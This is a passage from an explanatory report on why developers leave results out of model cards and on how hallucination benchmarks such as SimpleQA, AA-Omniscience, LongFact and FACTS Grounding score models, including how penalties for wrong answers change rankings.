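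A low score is hard to act on because it doesn't show the cause. The model may have invented a fact, the search component may have fetched the wrong document, or the instructions may have been unclear, and developers need further tests to tell which. Some of the practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed gave low priority to measuring a harm if they had no clear way to reduce it.

This makes sense for a team deciding what to work on, but it is a poor reason to leave a result out of a model card, because the reader is making a different decision. A hospital that learns a model often contradicts its source documents can choose another model, even if nobody knows how to fix the first.

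### Skill, and what an ethics team changed

Large companies have these problems too. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied product teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and a survey with 332 responses, 182 of them about work with language models. In the survey, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, 46.5% said the choice of metrics was ad hoc, and 65.6% found evaluation by language models unreliable. Privacy rules also prevented some engineers from reading customers' prompts or the model's replies, which makes it hard to find out how often a product hallucinates in use.

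Part of the difficulty was the engineers' training, since software engineers are used to unit tests, small automatic checks that a program must pass every time. One participant had to explain to engineers that 63 failures on a benchmark could be acceptable, because the purpose was to find the system's limits. About a third of respondents had involved data scientists in writing tests, and nearly all of them found it useful (32.1% of all respondents found it useful and 1.4% did not).

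The pattern extends beyond Microsoft. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" covers work on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. More than 120 of the studies reported that even the people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it. Documentation has improved, and some practitioners' performance targets now include it. Few of the studies cover generative AI in depth, and these suggest that it has widened the gaps in knowledge.

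P7's case shows how expert help can change a model card. His organisation's ethics team contacted him and helped write the section on bias, risks and limitations. The team tried to provoke the model into producing offensive content. P7 said this section was the only one "not written by developers".

Tang and colleagues also reproduce parts of a detailed card from a developer with this kind of support. The evaluators showed the model a picture of a person and asked it to write a résumé, a dating profile or an account of a recent arrest, then analysed the answers for gender and racial bias. The card describes the method, gives numerical results for gender, race and age, and reports what happened when testers tried to provoke harmful answers. It even discloses that the model will offer a medical diagnosis if asked.

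This is good evidence against the claim that bias and offensive output are too hard to document. The evaluators chose a few tasks and some personal characteristics and told readers what they had done, without needing a definition that every culture would accept. This doesn't prove that anyone can produce a single valid toxicity score for a general-purpose model, but a model card can be useful without one.

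The evidence is weaker for hallucination. The parts of the card that Tang and colleagues reproduce contain only a general warning about factual accuracy, similar to P4's warning. Specialists seem to improve the reporting of whatever they specialise in. In P4's group, too, a colleague devoted to climate impact got the team to document its environmental effects systematically, but the group had no figure for hallucination.

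### Reputation, customers and regulation

For their survey of release reports, Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people in autumn 2025. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities (one of them a PhD student) and one for a civil society organisation.

Several interviewees explained why sensitive content, the category that includes hate speech, gets more attention than other social impacts. A university researcher said that companies "tend to be very focused on toxicity" because it threatens their reputations and they already manage it as a corporate risk. The researcher thought bias and unequal performance were less closely tied to reputation. A model designer at a US company agreed that sensitive content was "heavily prioritized", especially at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

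A third interviewee, from a startup, gave a different explanation. They said that people know more about how to measure sensitive content, and that it is easier to define once the evaluator has chosen a cultural background. P3 had called toxicity too hard for almost the opposite reason. The two views are compatible because P3 was thinking of a measure for all cultures and the startup employee was thinking of a measure for one.

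Concern for reputation gives companies good reason to test for abusive output before release, but equally good reason to withhold bad results. This may be why release reports contain so little detail on sensitive content, even though companies apparently test for it intensively. The incentive to test can also weaken. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* mentions participants' colleagues who thought measuring openly demeaning text was not worthwhile because current models were so unlikely to produce it.

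The US model designer called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed are consistent with this. In all four surveys that compared priorities within responsible AI, practitioners ranked privacy first, and privacy is also the area where regulation has been strongest. But studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found that even when companies formally required fairness testing, they rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it.

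The interviews by Reuel and colleagues need some caution because the interview guide told interviewers to show participants charts of the reporting trends and ask why they were occurring. Many answers are therefore interpretations of an industry-wide pattern, not accounts of a decision the speaker took part in. The researcher who stated the reputational motive most clearly did not work for a developer. The survey did not cover hallucination, but in the study by van der Maden and colleagues, a participant who worked on legal documents said that avoiding hallucinations was what his employer cared about most. Commercial pressure can therefore favour testing when errors have serious consequences for the customer.

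### Who agreed to be interviewed

Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 suitable practitioners and got one interview. They found the other 11 participants through professional contacts, social media and referrals. Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people at Microsoft, and fewer than 3% responded. Tang and colleagues recruited only in the US and the EU, and Harvey and colleagues' participants lived in North America and Europe. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues included participants from Asia, so this research provides very little evidence about Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open-weight models.

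People who volunteer for a study of documentation probably care about it more than most. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that earlier research focused on "champions" of responsible AI and may not apply to colleagues with no special interest in the subject. Harvey and colleagues say their sample probably contains too many people who had struggled with public tests.

Both biases probably make the interviews overstate how often developers leave out a property because it is hard to measure, and understate how often they do so because they don't care about it. Someone who tried to measure toxicity and failed has an experience to describe to a researcher, while someone who never considered measuring it is unlikely to reply to the email.

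### Which reasons would a better benchmark remove?

A hallucination benchmark that was valid, free, easy to run and already popular would remove P7's stated objection. It would also give P4 the rates he wanted if it distinguished between kinds of hallucination. A similar toxicity test with a stated audience would address P3's complaint about difficulty but not his reluctance to advertise weaknesses.

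Ready-made software and clear instructions would save time, and a suitable licence would remove some legal obstacles, but these would only partly solve the problems of skill and cost. Developers can easily misread the results of a benchmark even when it is simple to run. One study in the review by Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners applied every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant or whether they were appropriate. A practitioner in Harvey and colleagues' study described getting a number from a test and then having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?"

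P1's company already believed that benchmarks existed, so a better one would not directly change its priorities. It might do so indirectly if all of the company's competitors published scores on the same test. Customers could then notice that the company's score was missing, and leaving it out would start to put the company at a disadvantage. This depends on customers caring about the score, which none of these studies tested.

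A single benchmark would probably not satisfy everyone who complained about measurement, either. P7 wanted the test that everybody else used, but the practitioners in Harvey and colleagues' study wanted tests that fitted their own products. Half of those practitioners were also uncomfortable with public benchmarks because models may have trained on the questions. That becomes more likely as more developers use a test. Private tests reduce the risk, but outsiders can't use them to compare models.

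Having a benchmark does not determine who should run it. The original developer's score may not hold for a fine-tuned version, and the person who fine-tuned the model may assume that someone else has checked. P1's documentation told users to re-check the model's quality in their own application. This is sensible, but it leaves testing to people who may have less expertise than P1 and no obligation to publish their results.

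## How is hallucination measured on short factual questions?

In the simplest hallucination tests, evaluators give a model short factual questions and compare its replies with stored answers. These tests catch only factuality errors, because the model has no source text to misrepresent. It is fairly easy to decide whether a reply is right, but harder to decide how to score a wrong answer relative to a right one or an "I don't know". That choice affects which model ranks first.

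### From a question to a grade

AA-Omniscience, which Anthropic used in its September system card, is a well-documented benchmark of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* how they built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings.

Each question needs exactly one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write questions from authoritative sources, then revise or discard the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the revised question asks for a Privy Council case from 2020. The team also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard. The team thinks only an expert in the field would know the answers.

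The model answers from memory, without web search or documents. It is instructed to give only the answer and told that saying it doesn't know is better than being wrong.

A second language model, the grader, then compares each reply with the stored answer, though it can make mistakes. One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coal coke, to one decimal place. The stored answer is 24.8, so the grader marks "24.8" correct, "28.0" incorrect and "25" partially correct, since it is accurate but not precise enough. If the tested model replies that it doesn't know, the grader counts this as an abstention, even if the reply also suggests possible answers. In an example from the grader's instructions, a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as an abstention even though the stored answer is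 Ginet.

### The main tests

Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021. Its 817 questions are designed to elicit popular misconceptions. One is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, which many people believe causes arthritis. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse, apparently because they had learned more of the misconceptions. A noncommittal reply counted as truthful, so the team also recorded whether each reply was informative.

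A high TruthfulQA score is now weak evidence that a model rarely hallucinates. The test covers one kind of error, and developers have had five years to train their models out of the misconceptions it includes. The multiple-choice version has a worse flaw: Kurzeja and Turner showed in January 2025 that a few simple rules about the wording of the options could reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question. TruthfulQA still appears in model cards because it is free and quick, standard testing software includes it, and many older models have scores to compare with. Hugging Face's public leaderboard for open-weight models also used it until 2024.

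OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. It has 4,326 questions on unrelated facts, such as the years when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI reported accuracy (correct answers as a share of all questions), accuracy on attempted questions, and an F-score that combines the two. In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a subset of 1,000 questions. They removed duplicates, corrected wrong answers, balanced the topics and revised the grader's instructions, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

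PersonQA is a private OpenAI test of public facts about people. In its April 2025 system card, OpenAI reported 59% accuracy and a 33% hallucination rate for its o3 model, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. o3 answered more questions correctly and also hallucinated about twice as often, because it attempted more questions. The card gave no formula for the hallucination rate, and outsiders can't work it out because OpenAI hasn't released the questions.

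AA-Omniscience originally had 6,000 questions, 600 of them public, on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis replaced it in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, corrected errors, added new questions and changed the grading model. Most models score lower on the new version, and the company warns against comparing scores between versions. Anthropic's score of 0.57 for Claude Mythos 5.1 (57 on Artificial Analysis's scale) dates from before the change.

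| Test | Questions | Main scores |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (2021) | 817 | Share of truthful replies; share both truthful and informative |
| SimpleQA (2024) | 4,326 | Accuracy; accuracy on attempted questions; F-score |
| SimpleQA Verified (2025) | 1,000 | As for SimpleQA |
| PersonQA | Unpublished | Accuracy; hallucination rate |
| AA-Omniscience v1 (2025) | 6,000 | Accuracy; hallucination rate; right minus wrong |
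| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (2026) | 3,000 | As for v1 |

### How the formula changes the ranking

Suppose a developer asks three models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 30 right and 14 wrong, and abstains on 56. Model C gets 90 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 2.

| | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 30% | 90% | C, A, B |
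| Wrong answers, over all questions | 40% | 14% | 8% | C, B, A |
| Wrong answers, over attempted questions | 44% | 32% | 8% | C, B, A |
| Wrong answers, over questions not answered correctly | 80% | 20% | 80% | B, then A and C tied |
| Right minus wrong | 10 | 16 | 82 | C, B, A |

A is more accurate than B but does worse on every other measure. C is the best model on four of the five measures but ties for last on the remaining one, the fourth, which Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate".

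Each formula answers a reasonable question. Wrong answers over all questions is how often someone who asked these questions would receive a false answer. Dividing by attempted questions instead gives the chance that an answer is wrong once the model has committed to one. Artificial Analysis's rate describes what a model does when it can't produce the right answer. With *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions, it is

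*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

This rate helps show whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. It is a poor measure of how many false statements users will see, because the denominator shrinks as the model answers more questions correctly. For example, models A and C have the same rate, but A gave five times as many wrong answers.

The rate can even rise when a model improves. If C learned the answer to one of the two questions it had abstained on, it would have 91 right, 8 wrong and 1 abstention. Its hallucination rate would rise from 8/10 (80%) to 8/9 (89%), although none of its replies would be worse.

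A model that can answer few questions correctly can also easily get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer the rest. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%, followed by a model at 12%. A model as small as MiniCPM5-1B can't have been able to answer most of the questions correctly, so it must have declined to answer them.

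Rankings of real models also change with the formula. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it led on right minus wrong with 13 points, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. But Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini had much the same profile as model A, except that it led the table because so few competitors scored above zero.

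### Results from autumn 2026

These hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience v1.1 are calculated only over the questions that each model did not answer correctly. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Not given | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
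| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

The model in third place, LFM3-1.7B, is also very small. The table omits Claude Fable 5.2, which at maximum effort leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard on both accuracy (79%) and net score (right minus wrong, 67). These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate was roughly 12/21, or 57%. Even the model with the best net score therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right, although rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%.

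Published hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon seem to conflict. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 11% in October, and *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2% in November. The October article's main results are for high effort, while the 4.2% is probably for medium effort, since the leaderboard lists 4% for Carbon at that setting. Voss mentions a benchmark update on 7 November, which might have changed the figure slightly, but both articles appear to use version 1.1. If effort explains the gap, more reasoning made Carbon more likely to give wrong answers, possibly because a model that reasons for longer more often finds a plausible answer and gives it instead of abstaining.

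According to the summary of Voss's article, Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but this leaves out the denominator. Voss also reports that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so the 4.2% applies to at most the remaining 55%. Carbon therefore gave wrong answers to no more than about 2.3% of the whole test. Neither percentage estimates how often it hallucinates in everyday use, where most questions are much easier and the model may be able to search the web.

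### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that common scoring rules contribute to hallucination. The article followed a September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

Their argument has two parts. The first is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Imagine a collection of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and a program that has to sort them. A language model can do the sorting if it calls a statement valid whenever it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

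error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and the misclassification rate is the share of statements it wrongly classifies as valid or erroneous. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above its cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small.

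A question about a person's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small. A person's name gives no clue to the date, so a model can't infer a birthday that is missing from its training text. It will sometimes produce a wrong date, even if everything in that text was true. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, because the training text mentions them often.

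This result describes a model straight after pretraining. Developers then train it further, and could teach it to abstain when it is unsure. The second part of the argument is about why they haven't done this more thoroughly. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while an abstention earns 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. A student should answer every question on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers for the same reason.

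Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of the popular benchmarks they reviewed score answers simply as right or wrong. They argue that developers end up selecting models that guess because they choose training data, methods and finished models partly by these scores. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

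SimpleQA's F-score only partly fixes this. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, which works out as

*F* = 2*c* / (*N* + *c* + *i*),

where *N* is the number of questions. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator, so a guess raises the score whenever *p* is greater than *F*/2. A model with an F-score of 0.5 gains from any guess that is more than 25% likely to be right. Since *F* can't exceed 1, the score never asks for more than 50% confidence.

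### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to take points away for wrong answers, as some exams do. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. The expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is greater than zero only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). Call this threshold *t*. Solving *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) for *L* gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

An evaluator who wants a model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure should therefore deduct 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for each error. Scoring right answers minus wrong ones deducts one point per error (*L* = 1), which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. An equivalent rule gives 0 for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold, *t*, for an abstention, which some test-takers may find easier to follow.

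The three models from the earlier example would get these totals:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 16 | 82 |
| 75% | 3 | −70 | −12 | 66 |
| 90% | 9 | −310 | −96 | 18 |

The ranking of A and B reverses when *L* is about 0.77, which corresponds to a threshold of about 43%. Someone who just wants ideas to check might reasonably prefer A, while someone who acts on the answers without checking them should prefer B, or neither if each error is very harmful. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that no single penalty suits every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

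The table is somewhat unfair to A and B, though, because they might have abstained more if the prompt had stated the 9-point penalty for an error.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question includes the scoring rule. For example, the instructions might include a rule that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the model would be instructed to make its best guess. They want existing benchmarks to adopt open rubrics because a separate hallucination test has little influence if dozens of more prominent tests still reward guessing.

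AA-Omniscience does this only in part. Its instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not by how much. It also has limited influence on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks and gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Under these weights, the benchmark's contribution to model C's index score would fall from 10.0 points to about 9.7 if the model learned one more answer, because the rise in its hallucination rate would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

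To test their proposal, Kalai and colleagues ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice and checks whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise, it abstains. In the first round, the prompts did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published accuracy and net scores.

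| | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Right minus wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The method cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by about two thirds, but it also lowered accuracy by ten points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would probably have rejected it. This is good evidence that measuring accuracy alone can make a worthwhile safeguard look harmful.

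The team then repeated the experiment with the scoring rule in the prompt. Even without the two-answer method, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, so both models could adjust their behaviour when the prompt included the penalty. When the team instead told the models there was no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Its original accuracy was lower partly because it tended not to guess, and an ordinary accuracy score can't separate that from a lack of knowledge.

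With the rules stated, the two-answer method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the prompt forbade abstention, so the team had the model choose the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of abstaining. The gains were also only one or two points. Without the method, the models adjusted to the stated penalty, but not enough. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by refusing to answer anything.

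### Would models abstain too much?

Critics worry that penalties would make models useless. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance on, say, 30% of their questions. If so, companies would have a commercial reason to prefer confident models even with a better scoring rule.

The scores can also favour abstention. A model that refuses every question on AA-Omniscience gets a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 when the benchmark launched, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that no real model came close to refusing everything, since the most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions. They also suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score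 25 instead of 0, while one that refused every question would still score 0.

Kalai and colleagues' stronger reply is to test each model at several penalties for wrong answers, including zero. A model that always abstains scores nothing when there is no penalty, and one that always guesses does badly when the penalty is high. Only a model that adjusts how often it abstains would do well at every penalty. These tests show whether a developer could make a chatbot more or less cautious by changing its instructions, but they don't settle how cautious it should be by default.

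Another objection is that hardly anyone tells a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. A model might learn to follow the confidence threshold in a test prompt but still guess when a user asks a question without one. Evaluators could hide the penalty and test whether the model judges for itself how serious an error would be, but they would then have to decide how serious each error is.

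It is also unclear how much scoring rules have contributed to hallucination in practice. The SimpleQA experiment shows that a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject a useful safeguard, but not that any developer has done so. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish hallucination results alongside their other scores, so they look at more than accuracy. The commercial pressure that Xing describes would also produce models that guess, even if benchmarks didn't reward guessing.

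### What short questions leave untested

Short factual questions cover a narrow part of what people ask a model to do. Each question specifies which fact to supply, whereas a request for a biography leaves the choice of facts open, and the response may contain dozens of claims.

Many products let the model search the web, so a test without tools can overstate how often they give false answers. Jackson and colleagues argue that memory still matters, because a model that recognises the terms in a question can search for them more efficiently, and one that knows the limits of its knowledge can tell when it needs to search. This is plausible, but it is a reason to test a product both ways, since a developer can't infer the error rate with search from the rate without it.

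Grading answers only as correct, wrong or abstained also hides the difference between hedged guesses and confident errors, which Kim and colleagues wanted to preserve. Kalai and colleagues would like future tests to account for hedging. AA-Omniscience counts a response as an abstention when the model admits it doesn't know and then offers two suggestions. This rule is defensible, but it gives the model no credit for narrowing the answer to two names, one of them right.

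AA-Omniscience is entirely in English, and many of its sources are from the US and the UK. A model could score well on it and still invent facts about Indonesian law, or answer the same question correctly in English and wrongly in Swahili. Performance also varies by subject. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from the health questions than from the overall ranking. The 600 questions in the original public set were too few for reliable scores by subject, so the hospital would have had to rely on Artificial Analysis's results from the full set or write its own test.

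## How is hallucination measured in long answers and in answers based on a source?

A short factual question has one right answer, but a biography or a legal memo can contain dozens of claims that nobody specified in advance. To check a long answer, evaluators split it into individual claims and look for evidence for each. If the user supplied a document, the evidence must come from that document, and the test measures faithfulness errors. Otherwise the evidence usually comes from the web, and the test measures factuality errors. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

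### Splitting an answer into claims

The method became standard through FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. They asked models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, split each biography into statements that each made one claim, and checked the statements against Wikipedia. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims. Wikipedia supports the year and the prizes but not the birthplace, which was Warsaw.

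If a response makes *n* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, its precision is *S*/*n*, or 2/3 in this example. A model's FActScore is the average precision of its responses, excluding those in which it declined to answer. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google published LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that ask for detailed answers on 38 topics. They checked the answers with an automatic grader called SAFE, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia alone. It works in three steps, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues explain in *HalluHard* (2026):

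1. A language model splits the response into claims that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, the model writes a search query, reads the results and tries again, up to a total of five searches.
3. The model decides whether the search results support the claim.

A claim can fail this test and still be true, because the searches may miss the evidence.

The error rate also depends on how finely the grader splits the response into claims. Suppose a response contains one false claim and four true ones, for an error rate of 20%. A grader that split each true claim in two would find one error in nine claims, or 11%, in the same text. Two teams therefore need to use the same splitting instructions to compare their rates.

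### How much should an answer contain?

Precision alone favours a model that says little. Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of recall, which is how much of the desired information a response supplies. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer might include, so they chose a target number of supported claims, *K*:

recall = min(*S*/*K*, 1).

They then combined precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. Here are the results for two imaginary responses when *K* is 64:

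| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 12 | 64 |
| Supported claims | 9 | 48 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Recall | 9/64 = 14% | 48/64 = 75% |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.75 |

The two responses are equally precise, but B scores about three times as high because it is longer. The gap depends heavily on the target, *K*. With *K* = 12, A would score 0.75 and B 0.86, and with *K* = 9, both would score 0.86.

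Wei and colleagues used 64 because it was the median number of facts in the responses they collected. The target therefore reflects how much models wrote in 2024, which may not be how much readers want. Using it also means assuming that every question deserves the same amount of detail, that all supported claims are equally useful, and that a reader gains nothing from a 65th supported claim. These assumptions are tolerable for LongFact, whose questions call for detail, but they would not suit a user who wanted a two-sentence explanation. B also contains 16 unsupported claims and A only 3, so someone who planned to act on every claim without checking might prefer A.

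### What newer tests have changed

LongFact has become too easy for the best models. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 family reached a hallucination rate of around 1% on it, even without web search. They think the rate is so low partly because the questions are about well-documented topics.

They also criticise SAFE for reading only search-engine snippets. The evidence for a technical claim may be in a table or footnote that the snippet leaves out, and an ambiguous snippet can seem to confirm a false claim. Their grader opens web pages and PDFs, selects the relevant passages, and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has made five attempts. For about 120 claims, two people also judged whether the source supported the claim. The grader agreed with them 88% of the time, compared with 82% for SAFE.

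For the GPT-5 system card in August 2025, OpenAI used prompts from LongFact and FActScore but wrote its own grading procedure. Its o3 model listed the relevant claims in each response, then checked them in batches of ten with a web browser and marked each as true, false or unsure. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not the tested models could browse the web.

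These are error rates per claim, reported without a recall score, so readers can't tell whether the newer model also gave less information. The name "LongFact" in a system card therefore does not necessarily mean that the developer used SAFE or the F1 score. But the GPT-5 card includes the exact grading prompts in an appendix, which makes the test much easier to repeat.

### Answers based on a supplied document

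*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of faithfulness built at Google. The test has 1,719 prompts, half of them private. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), a user's request, and an instruction to rely only on the document. People wrote the requests, which include summarizing, question-answering and rewriting tasks in fields such as medicine, law and finance.

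Three language models from different companies grade each response. A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The final score averages the three graders' verdicts.

A model could avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model responds that the company "faced challenges". The document supports this response, but the response doesn't answer the question. The graders disqualify such responses and count them as inaccurate. This discourages evasive answers without setting a target number of claims, though the graders must then judge how much detail is enough.

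*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first leaderboard with 83.6%. The remaining 16.4% is the share of responses that failed, rather than the share of claims that were unsupported. If every response made 20 claims and addressed the request, and errors were independent, an 83.6% pass rate would mean about one unsupported claim in 110.

Google later updated the graders and made the test part of a larger suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the new version, 74.2%. Because the graders had changed, a lower score than on the first leaderboard does not show that models had become less faithful.

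Vectara, a company that makes software for answering questions from documents, has run a public leaderboard for faithfulness since 2023. Models summarise documents, and Vectara uses a trained classifier called HHEM to check whether each source supports its summary. Running the classifier on many models' summaries takes little compute, and summarising is a common use of these models.

A model can get a low hallucination rate on this kind of test by copying from the source. Alansari and Luqman point out that summaries made of sentences taken from the source are less prone to hallucination than summaries that paraphrase it. A low rate may therefore reflect cautious writing more than good understanding.

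By 2025 the leading models on the leaderboard also had similar scores, so Vectara introduced a harder dataset. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a grader that Vectara developed separately because of the limits of existing detection methods. FaithJudge is a language model that is given examples of hallucinations labelled by people, and it grades question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

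### Why a model can be faithful but know little

The FACTS suite tests the same models with a supplied document, from memory and with a search tool. These are some of the scores that Cheng and colleagues published, with each model's rank among 15 in brackets:

| Model | Supplied document | Memory | Search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% (4th) | 76.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% (2nd) | 30.7% (9th) | 60.0% (15th) |
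| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% (5th) | 30.6% (10th) | 73.2% (6th) |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% (14th) | 57.1% (4th) | 74.8% (4th) |

The percentages can be compared only within a column. Each question in the memory test is about a single fact, while a long response fails the document test if it contains even one unsupported claim. The search test also uses different questions from the memory test, so the higher scores in the last column don't show how much searching helped.

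Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as faithful to a document as Gemini 3 Pro, but far less accurate when answering from memory. A document supplies the facts, so a model only has to find and combine them without adding anything. A small model may do this well even if it has learned few facts.

A model that adds details from memory could do well on the memory test and badly on the document test, because even a true detail is a faithfulness error if the document does not support it. This might explain o3's scores, though Cheng and colleagues' results don't establish the cause.

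The memory column gives accuracy, which does not separate abstentions from wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 tends not to guess, so its 30.6% accuracy does not mean that it gave false answers to the other 69.4% of questions.

The suite's overall score is the average of these three tests and an image test. On that score, o3 (52.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (51.3) are close, although they have opposite strengths. A law firm that wanted contracts summarised would learn much more from the document scores alone. Google built the suite and its models took the top two places, but the scores for each test are also published, so readers don't have to rely on the overall ranking.

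### Citations, follow-up questions and web search

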